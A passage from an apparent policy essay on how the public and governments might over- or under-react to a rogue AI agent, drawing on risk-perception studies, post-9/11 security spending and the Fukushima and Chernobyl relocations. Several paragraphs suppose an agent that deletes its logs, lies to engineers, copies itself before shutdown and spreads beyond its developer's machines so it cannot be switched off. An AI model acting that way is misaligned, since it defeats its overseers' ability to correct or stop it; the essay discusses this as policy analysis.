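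People who cite these experiments as evidence of panic tend to overlook that a public that responds the same way at any probability will also respond too weakly when the danger is likely. Sunstein and Zeckhauser say so in a footnote. In the earlier example, the $2 billion order to cloud companies was worth $25 million if the chance of serious harm was 0.01% and $2.5 billion if it was 1%. A public that supports the order equally in both cases is right only when the chance is 1%. If the chance is 50%, the second order, which closes every data centre in the region for $40 billion and prevents a further 20% of the harm, is worth $50 billion. If voters are no more willing to make sacrifices than they were at 1%, they will resist a measure they should want.

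This matters most for an agent that looks harmless at first and turns out to be dangerous. Early on, probability neglect would favour measures that are too strong. Later, after investigators had found copies of the agent in, say, a power company's systems, it could leave the public no more willing to accept disruption than in the first week. The experiments can't show whether that would happen, since no participant learned that a risk had grown.

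In real emergencies, unlike in the laboratory, the public also doesn't get a reliable number. If officials say only that the chance of disaster is "low", a listener who ignores the word misses little information. A better number might not help much either. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite research in which discussing an unlikely danger increased people's concern even when most of the discussion was trustworthy reassurance, apparently because it helped them picture the danger. They also cite a study in which people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against every cause, including terrorism. The phrase "rogue AI" could have a similar effect, while "unauthorised process" probably would not.

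### Whether people get angry at a machine, or at its maker

Outrage, like fear, can lead people to neglect probability. In research that Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe, people considered the same level of radiation risk from nuclear waste, which somebody else had created, and from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. They saw the waste as much more threatening and were far more inclined to act on it. They reacted to the waste the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, but that difference did affect their answers about radon. Outrage had nearly as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Explaining how the risk compared with normal levels reduced this effect only modestly.

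An escaped agent is much more like nuclear waste than radon, because a company made it, profited from the work and exposed other people to the result. Sunstein and Zeckhauser also expect overreaction for a less emotional reason. People can demand too much protection from risks that others impose because they usually don't pay for it. The developer would pay for audits and fines, but the public would have to endure a week without online banking, so outrage should produce stronger demands to punish the company than to shut down the services through which the agent is spreading.

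That prediction assumes that people blame a company as readily for what its machine does as for what its employees do. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, tested this assumption with about 800 Americans. They all read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its hiring process gave women's applications lower ratings. Some read that a human-resources specialist had rated the applications, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 at the human and 61 at the algorithm. The difference disappeared once the researchers took into account how prejudiced participants thought the rater was. People were apparently less angry at the algorithm because they found it harder to see it as malicious. In other experiments, participants were also less likely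 to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The first 240 participants showed no significant difference in outrage, and the researchers then publicly registered a larger sample before recruiting more people. Five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination all found less outrage at algorithms, but the largest, with 1,503 people in Britain, found a gap of about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 in the main American experiment.

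Other experiments have produced different results. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four experiments with 1,252 people, who saw algorithms as more strongly motivated by sexism than humans who did the same thing. This was a conference poster with less detail than the full article, but the two share an author, so loyalty to the earlier finding can't explain the disagreement. In a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, citizens held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. They assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself rather than acquiring it. This suggests that people would hold a developer whose own agent escapes more responsible than a hospital that bought the agent.

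If Bigman and colleagues are right that people are calmer about machines because machines seem to have no motives, people are likely to be less calm about a machine that appears to have them. Unlike a résumé filter, an agent that deletes its logs, lies to an engineer or copies itself just before a shutdown looks as if it wants something, whether or not it does. So the finding probably applies much better to an agent that spreads because of a software fault than to one that evades capture.

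People can also turn against a machine without being angry at it. Dietvorst and his colleagues, who named this algorithm aversion, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. Bigman (2018) linked people's reluctance to let machines make moral decisions to the impression that machines lack a full human mind. After an agent escaped, this aversion might lead hospitals and banks to drop well-behaved AI systems that had nothing to do with the escape. That would be an overreaction, and it would do nothing about the escaped agent. It is hard to guess how common this would be, since Dietvorst and Bartels (2021) describe large differences between people in how much they tolerate the same algorithm.

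In a self-driving car accident, as with a rogue agent, a machine built by a company has hurt somebody. But much of the research on blame for these accidents concerns cars that share control with a person. Edmond Awad and his colleagues found that people blamed the driver more than the car when both made mistakes, while other experiments have found the reverse. A rogue agent has no driver, so the public would have to choose between blaming the agent, its developer and whoever carelessly gave it the opportunity to cause harm.

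### Why a digital threat may frighten people less

Workers surveyed by Carbone and colleagues rated malware and password theft as very risky but did not dread them much. People have lived with stolen passwords for decades, and most have suffered only minor inconvenience. If the first reports of a rogue agent describe it as a kind of computer virus, readers may see it the same way, as a serious problem for an IT department to handle.

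Both groups also rated their own risk as lower, on average, than that of people of the same age and computing skill, and the IT workers did so much more strongly. They can't all be safer than their peers, so some were overconfident. The overconfidence was greatest among the IT workers, whom an organisation would ask for advice during an attack, though they also reported more careful habits online, which could partly justify their ratings.

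Worry did not reliably lead to precautions either. Carbone and colleagues sorted the workers into four groups by their answers, and one with medium to high dread reported the lowest level of protective behaviour, such as checking where a link leads before clicking. The groups overlap heavily, so the labels matter less than the general finding that a worried person may still not take precautions.

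Kreps and Schneider, two political scientists, found something similar in international conflict, where Americans were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after other attacks with the same effects. They studied retaliation against an enemy, which differs from containing a program. A government can decide against retaliating and still order cloud companies to wipe their machines. But if people take damage less seriously because it was done through a computer, they may also accept less disruption to prevent it.

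Another source of complacency is the belief that somebody can always switch a computer off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts on whether "we can always just turn off the AI" if it behaves badly. Among those less familiar with scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 41% agreed, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. The survey can't show that learning about safety research changed anyone's mind, because people who already doubted the off switch may have been more likely to study it. But if 41% of the less familiar experts held this belief, it is probably not rare among people who have never worked in AI.

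The belief that engineers can simply turn a rogue agent off is badly wrong if the agent has copies on machines its developer doesn't own. A government that relied on this belief would respond too weakly in the early days, when containment is easiest. The belief could also lead to a sudden swing from complacency to alarm. People who hear for a week that engineers will turn the agent off, and then learn that they can't, have good reason to become much more frightened than people who were warned at the start.

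### Whether fear of AI is a moral panic

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) analyses the alarm about AI as a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public outrage that far exceeds the harm behind it. In Cohen's account, the press exaggerates a fairly minor incident, public figures condemn a group of people as a threat to society's values, experts offer diagnoses, and governments bring in controls that often outlast the panic. If that happened with a rogue agent, an emergency order meant to last a week might become a permanent rule, and its total burden would include every later year in which it did no good.

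Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic differs from Cohen's pattern because its loudest promoters are the people who sell the product. Chief executives and investors at the leading AI companies warn that the technology could be catastrophic while asking for the money and energy to build it faster than China. They see the warnings as marketing, because saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is very powerful. The warnings also encourage people to think of AI as a single creature with a will of its own, which draws attention away from the companies and their decisions.

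They also argue that the word "AI" doesn't refer to any one class of technology, so policies that govern "AI" as a whole will fail. That claim is too strong, since governments regulate "vehicles" and "chemicals" with some success. But treating AI as one thing could still misdirect the response to a rogue agent. At protests, posters of killer robots appear next to statistics about how much water chatbots use. A politician who wanted to satisfy all the protesters could pass a broad law against AI that did nothing to help engineers find copies of an escaped agent.

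Fear of rogue agents is harder to dismiss as panic than fear of AI in general. Marketing gives companies a reason to exaggerate what AI might do one day, but when one of their own agents escapes, they have an incentive to play it down, to reassure customers and avoid lawsuits. Someone who discounts a chief executive's speech about extinction should therefore not discount the company's incident report in the same way, and should perhaps assume the incident was more serious than reported.

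A fear can also be both amplified and well founded. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause strong public concern and large effects on society. They linked the experts' technical estimates to psychology, social life and culture. Evidence of amplification explains why a reaction is as large as it is, but it doesn't show how large the danger is, because the press can exaggerate a serious danger too.

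Expert opinion gives the fear some support, but not much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so these concerns stand out, but about three-quarters of the experts left each of them out of their top three. The leading category also includes attacks that people carry out with AI, which may worry experts more than agents acting alone.

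Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have directly tested Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that apocalyptic stories distract people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to a summary by the Zurich digitalisation initiative DIZH. Participants who read dramatic warnings about AI and humanity's future remained highly concerned about present problems such as job losses and discrimination, and worried more about these than about the distant scenarios. The experiments measured concern, so we can't tell from them whether legislators with limited time are as good at attending to both.

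### Which way each feature pushes

In the table, "moderate" means that several experiments on comparable dangers broadly agree, and "weak" means that the evidence is indirect, contradictory or mostly from one study. The table has no "strong" ratings because none of these studies included questions about an agent that had escaped and was spreading.

| Feature | Direction of bias | Strength of evidence |
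|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Over-response while serious harm is unlikely, under-response if it becomes likely | Moderate for unlikely harm, though the samples were small; weak for likely harm |
| Built by a company | Over-response, mostly in demands to punish the developer | Moderate |
| Autonomous | Less anger if the agent seems to have no motives, possibly more if it seems to have them | Weak, because the experiments conflict |
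| Novel | Slight over-response because it is strange, offset by the lack of remembered disasters | Weak |
| Digital | Under-response, with a risk of sudden alarm if switching the agent off fails | Weak |

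## Responses to terrorism after September 2001

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners, and about 3,000 people died. Many Americans then stopped flying, and their government spent heavily on preventing another attack. This reaction is a real example of how a frightened country behaves, which experiments with arsenic and electric shocks can only suggest. It supports the view that public fear leads to too strong a response better than any other case does, because researchers have estimated both the deaths it caused and the money it cost.

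### Driving instead of flying

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some Americans who were afraid to fly had driven instead and died as a result. Driving about 12 miles carries the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. His first test, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), covered only the last three months of 2001 and estimated 353 extra road deaths, more than the number of people who died aboard the four planes.

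Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, extended the test to a full year. Passenger miles flown were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where Americans do much of their long-distance driving, had been growing by about 1% a year. In the three months after the attacks, it was 5.2% higher than a year earlier. Growth stayed unusually high until September 2002 and then fell back.

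To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer averaged the fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine to each average because fatal crashes in 2001 had been running about nine a month higher before the attacks. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline by 317 in the last three months of 2001 and by 1,188 in the following nine months, for a total of 1,505. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that gives an estimated 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 aboard the planes.

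If the estimate is right, avoiding planes was an over-response even by the alarmed standards of the time. It would have been safer than driving only if the skipped flights would have killed about 1,600 of the people who avoided them, equivalent to roughly 25 more hijacked planes with as many people aboard as those of September 11. Americans gave up at most about a fifth of their flying in the months for which Gigerenzer reports air travel, so this would have required more than a hundred hijackings across the country in a year. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that any security expert would have predicted dozens of attacks over many years (Mueller and Stewart 2011, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*), which is still far below that rate.

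*Driving fatalities after 9/11*, by the economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, gives a larger estimate, based on a statistical model that allows for time trends, weather, road conditions and other factors. One version of the paper attributes 344 road deaths a month in late 2001, and about 2,170 in all, to travellers' response to the attacks. The published version gives 327 a month and a total of up to 2,300. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported that an early draft had put the toll at 1,200.

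A rate of 327 deaths a month would mean about 980 deaths in the last three months of 2001, almost three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period. Both estimates subtract an expected number of deaths from the actual number, so they depend heavily on how the researchers calculated the expected number. It is reasonable to believe that the reaction killed hundreds of people, and probably more than a thousand, but no single total is reliable.

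Fear of flying also doesn't explain all of these deaths. The economists calculated that additional miles driven account for only about 185 of the 327 deaths a month. Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun that people either feared flying or disliked the new security checks. If they disliked the checks, the government's own measures pushed them onto the roads. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays and costs led to at least 500 extra road deaths a year because people drove short trips instead of flying.

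### Stress, distance and the Spanish exception

*Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009) applied what its abstract calls a more systematic analysis to Gigerenzer's three months of data. It found no significant national increase in miles driven or deaths. Deaths did rise significantly in the Northeast, the region closest to the attacks in New York, and so did fatal accidents in which police cited someone for alcohol or drugs. On this account, stress made people drive worse. Stecklov and Goldstein (2004), in *Terror attacks influence driving behavior in Israel*, similarly found that fatal accidents there rose 35% three days after an attack.

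The location of the deaths also makes it less plausible that they rose simply because people drove instead of flying. Deaths on long drives that replaced flights should have occurred mostly on interstates. But according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving*, Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan found that local roads accounted for 45% of the increase. Miles driven on rural interstates rose 4% more than expected, while deaths there rose only 1% more than expected.

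However, the evidence that driving did not increase nationally is weak. It comes from a comparison of nine monthly totals, which had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size the data showed. State figures are clearer. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving per inhabitant averaged 27 miles more than a year earlier, compared with a usual increase of about 10 miles. Driving rose more in states near New York, but the length of highway per inhabitant was a stronger predictor of the increase. Traffic deaths rose where driving rose. Deaths per mile also rose, by about 4% nationally and almost 11% in the Northeast, so the two explanations could both be partly right.

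After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no rise in fatal road accidents. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cycles of Dread* reports that rail travel fell only briefly and that road traffic fell too. Gigerenzer suggests that road deaths did not rise because Spaniards depended less on cars than Americans did, had better public transport and had lived with terrorism for decades. Spain had 586 cars per 1,000 people in 2004, while the United States had 808 in 2001.

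So fear did damage where people had an easy but more dangerous alternative. If people stopped using AI systems after a rogue agent escaped, the harm would also depend on what they did instead. If a hospital switched off software that catches dangerous drug combinations and asked tired staff to do the checking, more patients might die. A customer who telephoned her bank instead of using its chatbot would lose only time.

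### How many attacks homeland security would have to prevent

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked whether the government's response was worth its cost. By their count, the United States spent over $1 trillion more on domestic homeland security in the decade after 2001 than it would have at its earlier rate, including indirect costs such as airport delays. Their main calculation used a narrower figure of $75 billion for 2009, made up of $50 billion for federal homeland security, $15 billion for intelligence, and $10 billion for state and local governments. It left out private security, insurance, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which cost $150 billion that year. Each omission makes the spending look like better value.

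Their method uses the same four quantities as the cost-benefit test. Mueller and Stewart (2014) later presented it in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* as a back-of-the-envelope tool that anyone could use.

They assumed that the security in place before 2001 and the public's new vigilance cut the risk by 50%, and that the extra spending cut it by another 45 percentage points, leaving 5%. The 45-point figure is a high estimate, since the cheapest and most effective measures usually come first. They took $100 million as a high estimate of the loss from a small successful attack, such as the car bomb that failed in Times Square in 2010. The break-even number of attacks is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 a year, more than four a day.

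That number appears to be about twice what it should be. Mueller and Stewart define the probability as the chance of a successful attack if the government had added no new measures. Older measures and public vigilance have already halved the risk in that case, so the new spending cuts it from 50% of its original level to 5%. That is a 90% reduction, so the correct divisor is 0.9. The table shows both versions.

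| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Break-even rate, Mueller and Stewart | Break-even rate with a 90% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Small bombing | 1,667 a year | 833 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year | 17 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year | 1 every 2.4 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb in Manhattan | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 60 years |

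Even with the correction, the spending isn't justified against ordinary terrorism, because it would still have to prevent an implausible 833 bombings a year. The correction matters more for the largest attacks. An official who expected another September 11 every two years would have been right to approve the whole budget.

In 2002, intelligence agencies estimated that up to 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States. Given what officials knew at the time, the first rush of spending on homeland security is hard to condemn. But the budget kept growing even after the FBI reported, by 2005, that it hadn't found a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the country. Federal spending on homeland security rose from about $20 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009.

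The Department of Homeland Security seems never to have made the calculations that might have stopped this over-response. Mueller and Stewart found only one published estimate of how much any of its measures reduced risk. They found the likelihood of an attack described only in words such as "high" and "imminent". The department sometimes scored targets by adding points for likelihood to points for vulnerability and consequences, so a target with no chance of being attacked could still qualify for protection. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had little confidence in most of the department's risk analyses. The clearest over-response was therefore the failure to cut back when the evidence improved. A government could partly guard against the same failure by setting a review date when it issues an emergency order against a rogue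 AI agent.

### Objections to the calculation

Defenders of the spending can reply that attacks were rare because it deterred them. Mueller and Stewart answer that terrorism would have to kill more than 3,000 Americans every year to approach the level of risk that regulators usually call unacceptable, one death a year per 100,000 people. Even if every plot exposed since 2001 had succeeded, the toll would have been much lower. This leaves out plots that people abandoned or never started because security looked too tight. But transnational terrorism had killed an average of fewer than 500 people a year worldwide over several decades. If the spending was what kept the risk below the unacceptable level, it must have prevented terrorism on a scale never recorded.

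Some of the protection was also free. Passengers and crew stopped a man who tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe in 2001, and another who tried with a bomb in his underwear in 2009. A street vendor reported the smoking car in Times Square that turned out to hold a bomb.

Another objection concerns tail risk, the small chance of an enormous loss. On the corrected figures, a one-in-sixty annual chance of a nuclear bomb in Manhattan would be enough to justify the entire budget, but only if the budget removed 90% of that risk. Shoe checks and concrete barriers outside office buildings can't do that, and most of the money went on defending against much smaller attacks. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone worried about nuclear terrorism should pay for measures against nuclear terrorism. If the nuclear risk was the real justification, most of the spending was misdirected.

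The weakest part of their case is its reliance on the historical record. Mueller (2004), in *A False Sense of Insecurity?*, pointed out that no terrorist attack other than September 11 had killed more than 329 people, and argued that extreme events are often aberrations rather than signs of what is coming. An analyst who applied the same reasoning in August 2001 would have concluded that an attack killing 3,000 people was hardly worth preparing for. This is the Lucretius problem again. Mueller and Stewart can fairly answer that people who expect a break with history have often been wrong too. In 1996 the terrorism scholar Walter Laqueur wrote that some groups would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. In their view, that prediction had failed by 2011.

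Some security measures can be worth their cost even when total spending is excessive. Stewart and Mueller's *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* considers a package of measures against a repeat of September 11. The package would install secondary barriers to protect the cockpit whenever its door opens, at $13.5 million a year for all US aircraft. It would also double the budget for training and arming pilots to $44 million and cut the budget for air marshals by three-quarters to $300 million. If the barriers reduced the chance of a $200 billion attack by only 10%, the break-even probability would be 13.5 million ÷ (0.1 × 200 billion), or about one attack in 1,500 years. Rejecting them would require extraordinary confidence that such attacks are rarer than that.

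### Why governments buy what voters can see

Public fear can explain why a government acts, but not why it would choose poor measures over good ones. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, offers an explanation using a mathematical model of voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The government can spend both on measures that voters can observe, such as screening passengers for bombs, and on measures they cannot, such as infiltrating terrorist groups. Each observable measure works against one tactic, while the unobservable measures work against terrorism in general.

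Voters can reward a government only for the security measures they see. This causes no problem if the government cares about security exactly as much as voters do, because it will fund hidden measures anyway. But a government may care less about terrorism than voters do, or may want to keep resources for its own purposes, which economists call rent-seeking. Such a government spends more than is best for society on visible measures that win votes, such as airport scanners, at the expense of hidden ones, such as informants, that might make people safer.

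Terrorists make this worse by switching tactics when the government blocks one, so a visible measure protects people less than it seems to. Screening passengers covers most of the danger if terrorists can only hijack or bomb planes, but little of it if they can also attack trains, markets and stadiums. A good informant is useful against all of these plots. The model therefore predicts the worst misallocation when terrorists have many tactics to choose from.

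Bueno de Mesquita's remedy is to make re-election more valuable, so that the government has more to lose by disappointing voters on security. Voters could do this, for example, by demanding less of the government in other areas, but they seem unlikely to organise that.

A model of this kind shows that the incentives are enough to produce the error, but not how much of the real budget they explain. Some spending fits the pattern. In 2010 the Department of Homeland Security began deploying full-body scanners in airports at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had called a cost-benefit study important, and Mueller and Stewart found no sign that the department did one. But a department that was simply careless with money would have done the same.

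Voters' concern can also do damage when everyone has good intentions. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* models a government, a minority community and a representative voter who all want to prevent terrorism. When the voter cares more about prevention, the government intensifies the measures it controls directly, the community cooperates less, and security may fall. A government dealing with a rogue agent could face a similar problem with AI companies, because it would need their logs and their engineers' help. If it responded to public anger with raids and prosecutions, the next company to lose control of an agent might take longer to report it.

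Bueno de Mesquita's distinction between security measures that voters can see and those they can't suggests that, if an AI agent went rogue, an official would be tempted to close a data centre because voters would notice. Few voters would notice engineers at a dozen companies cancelling stolen passwords and sharing evidence of the agent's activity, although that might contain it better. The government could therefore do too much of what voters see and too little of what they don't, and a forecaster who looked only at total spending could miss the under-response.

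### Neglect first, then excess

There were warnings before 2001. Al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in Africa in 1998 and the warship USS Cole in 2000. After the embassy bombings, President Clinton ordered military strikes that Mueller and Stewart call apparently counterproductive. He made no notable response to the attack on the Cole. Terrorism was already a high government priority, but the official commission on the September 11 attacks found a number of failures.

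A muted response isn't necessarily too weak, but officials probably should have protected cockpits better before September 2001. An official in 2000 who put the chance of a catastrophic hijacking at even one in a thousand a year could have justified a measure as cheap and effective as the barriers in the earlier calculation, without foreseeing the actual plot. This argument still relies partly on hindsight, because few people at the time would have put the possible loss at $200 billion.

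The response to the same threat therefore seems to have been too weak before September 2001 and too strong for years afterwards. The danger may not have changed much between 10 and 12 September, but by the 12th voters had seen the harm. Airliners were arguably safer by then, because passengers knew what hijackers might do and would fight back.

The journalist James Fallows, quoted by Mueller and Stewart, explains why excessive security is then hard to reverse. If a politician calls for more security and no attack follows, the measures seem to have worked; if an attack does follow, the country seems to need more. A politician who calls for less can never be proved right and will be blamed for any attack. Before a disaster, the incentives favour doing too little, as they do for an official who could act early against a rogue agent, but they reverse once the harm is visible.

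Public fear didn't determine how much governments spent. Britain seems to have faced a greater internal threat than the United States, yet it spent less than half as much on homeland security in proportion to its size, and its politicians don't seem to have suffered for it. Spain and Britain relied mainly on police work after the bombings in Madrid and London. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a suicide bomber killed 241 of them in 1983, and he still won re-election in 1984. Attacks create pressure to act, but leaders often have considerable freedom in deciding how to respond.

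### What a rogue agent would share with this case

The United States began to over-respond to terrorism only after about 3,000 people had been killed in one morning, on television. A rogue agent that has stolen data or broken into a company's servers is closer to the 2000 attack on the USS Cole, so the American experience is a reason to expect too weak a response at that stage. Based on the same experience, too strong a response would be more likely if an agent killed many people at once.

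In 2005, when the FBI had yet to find a sleeper cell, its director, Robert Mueller, said he remained very concerned about what the bureau was not seeing. Officials might find it just as hard to show that the threat from a rogue AI agent had gone. Once an agent had spread, it would be hard to prove that no copy survived on some neglected server, so the emergency could drag on, although a running copy would at least leave traces.

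Whether Bueno de Mesquita's model applies depends on what a rogue agent does when people block it. An agent that changes its methods, or moves from one cloud company to another, resembles terrorists who switch tactics, so visible measures against one route would be a poor use of resources. If it keeps copying itself in the same way, one well-chosen measure could stop it, and the measure's visibility to voters would do no harm.

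The $75 billion a year in security spending was about $250 per American, much of it hidden in taxes, and few voters had any reason to oppose it. By contrast, an order to take cloud services offline would cost particular companies large sums within days. They would lobby against it, and their customers would notice the outage at once. A decade of unexamined spending is therefore less likely for containment measures than for scanners, although a government could still impose many cheap and useless rules on AI companies without much resistance.

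Terrorism also had decades of casualty figures, while no comparable record exists for agents that escape and spread. Mueller and Stewart could therefore call 833 bombings a year absurd, but a critic of an emergency order against a rogue agent would have no such benchmark. An agent that copies itself could also spread much faster than al-Qaeda's cells did. After the first months, the government could have taken a year to study body scanners at little risk. A year's delay while an agent was still copying itself could lead to losses far greater than the price of the scanners.

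## Responses to nuclear accidents and child abduction

Nuclear accidents in rich countries and kidnappings of children by strangers both led to restrictions that lasted for years or decades. They killed far fewer people at a time than the attack that alarmed Americans about terrorism, which killed about 3,000 in a morning. This makes them useful comparisons for rogue AI agents, which have not caused mass casualties either.

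### Moving people away from reactors

Three accidents did most to shape public fear of nuclear power. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but little radiation escaped. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, killing about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spreading radioactive material across Europe. In 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

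More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes after the Fukushima nuclear accident, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*. More than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia. They had not received excessive doses of radiation, but buses had taken them away from the medical care that kept them alive. At the *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, the surgeon Toyoaki Sawano said that nobody had planned for such a large release of radioactive material.

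*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* estimates that the 191 residents of three nursing homes lost a total of 11,000 days of life expectancy, or about two months each, because of a hurried evacuation on 22 March. If staff and residents had stayed until a planned evacuation on 20 June, they would have lost 27 days in total to radiation. Even if they had stayed long enough to receive 100 millisieverts each, a dose most people would find alarming, they would have lost about 5,800 days to radiation. The June evacuation might also have killed some frail people, but careful transport would probably have saved many of those who died as a result of the hurried one.

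The total number of deaths caused by the evacuation is uncertain. The newspaper Tokyo Shimbun counted 1,232 by March 2015, using figures from local governments. Local committees certify these deaths when families apply, and *Indirect Disaster‐Related Deaths Among Hemodialysis Patients* notes that the committees have no unified national guidelines. *Necessity of long-term support after disasters* (Yamamoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2025) explains that some committees follow criteria that often exclude deaths more than six months after a disaster, while the city of Minamisoma considered each case individually. Depending on how strict the committees were, the count could miss people whose health declined slowly or include people who would have died anyway.

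These deaths don't prove that the order to leave was wrong. In March 2011 nobody knew how much worse the accident would get, and an official who waited for certainty might have exposed thousands of people to a dangerous dose. There is a much stronger case that officials over-responded by keeping people away for so long. They lifted the order for Iitate, Tomioka and Namie only in spring 2017, according to the industry publication World Nuclear News (2019), in *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*.

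*J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) tested whether long-term relocation was worth its cost. The J-value is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that it would be reasonable to pay for the life expectancy it adds, so a value above 1 means the measure costs too much. By this test, relocation was not justified for the 160,000 people who moved away long-term after Fukushima. After Chernobyl, it was justified for 26% to 62% of the roughly 115,000 people whom the authorities moved in 1986 and for none of the 220,000 whom they moved from 1990 onwards. That amounts to only 9% to 22% of the 335,000 people relocated after Chernobyl.

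The second Chernobyl relocation is the clearer mistake. Officials had already had four years to measure the contamination, and the South West Nuclear Hub's *J-Value Rating Service For Assessing Nuclear Safety Systems* puts the benefit at no more than three months of life. One of the J-value's developers leads that project, so it does not independently confirm Waddington and colleagues' result, but their result also agrees with a 1992 study for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the European Commission. This kind of analysis favours the alternative Ashley describes, a short evacuation followed by intensive clean-up and an early return.

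Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson challenged the analysis in print, and *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2019) defended it. One objection is that people have reasons other than life expectancy for leaving contaminated land. A farmer who can't sell her rice and a father who won't let his children play outside lose a great deal even if neither ever gets cancer. A fuller calculation would count those losses, but also the homes, jobs and neighbours that people lost by leaving.

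### Closing reactors in Japan

Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, Japan had stopped producing nuclear power. Utilities burned more imported coal, gas and oil, which raised household electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because they could afford less heating.

They used regional differences in how much prices rose. Each region had one electricity company, and the government had to approve its prices, so prices were unlikely to have risen because local households suddenly wanted more electricity.

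| Region | Nuclear share of electricity before 2011 | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Using monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities for 2007 to 2014, Neidell and colleagues estimated that a 10% rise in electricity prices reduced electricity use by about 3% after a two-month delay. People cut back more in winter than in summer. The researchers also estimated that each extra day below freezing, compared with mild weather, raised the monthly death rate by about 0.67%, mainly through heart disease and strokes. They then found that cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive, but only below freezing, as would be expected if the cause was people saving on heating.

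From 2011 to 2014, temperatures below freezing caused an average of 1,683 deaths a year in the cities. Neidell and colleagues attributed 320 of these deaths a year to higher prices, or 1,280 over the four years. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean more than 4,500 deaths.

That estimate probably somewhat overstates the shutdown's effect. Prices rose 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, and oil was expensive in 2012, so some of the increase elsewhere would have happened even with every reactor running. On the other hand, Neidell and colleagues left out deaths from the extra air pollution.

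The 2019 paper compares these deaths with the 1,232 evacuation deaths and a projected 130 deaths from radiation, and concludes that stopping nuclear power contributed to more deaths than the accident. This comparison became a headline, but it doesn't show whether closing the other reactors was the right decision, because the benefit of closing them was the chance of preventing another accident. The abstract of the published version, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, omits the comparison.

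If another accident would kill about 1,360 people, and closing the reactors caused 4,500 deaths in four years, the closures saved lives overall only if they prevented more than three accidents in that time. Even if the closures caused only 1,300 deaths, they would have had to prevent almost one accident in those four years to break even. An accident also ruins land and businesses, but replacing nuclear power cost Japan about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of its national income, not counting any deaths. This comparison could easily justify closing the reactors for a few months to check their tsunami defences, but keeping nearly all of them closed until at least August 2015 is much harder to defend.

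### Closing reactors in Germany

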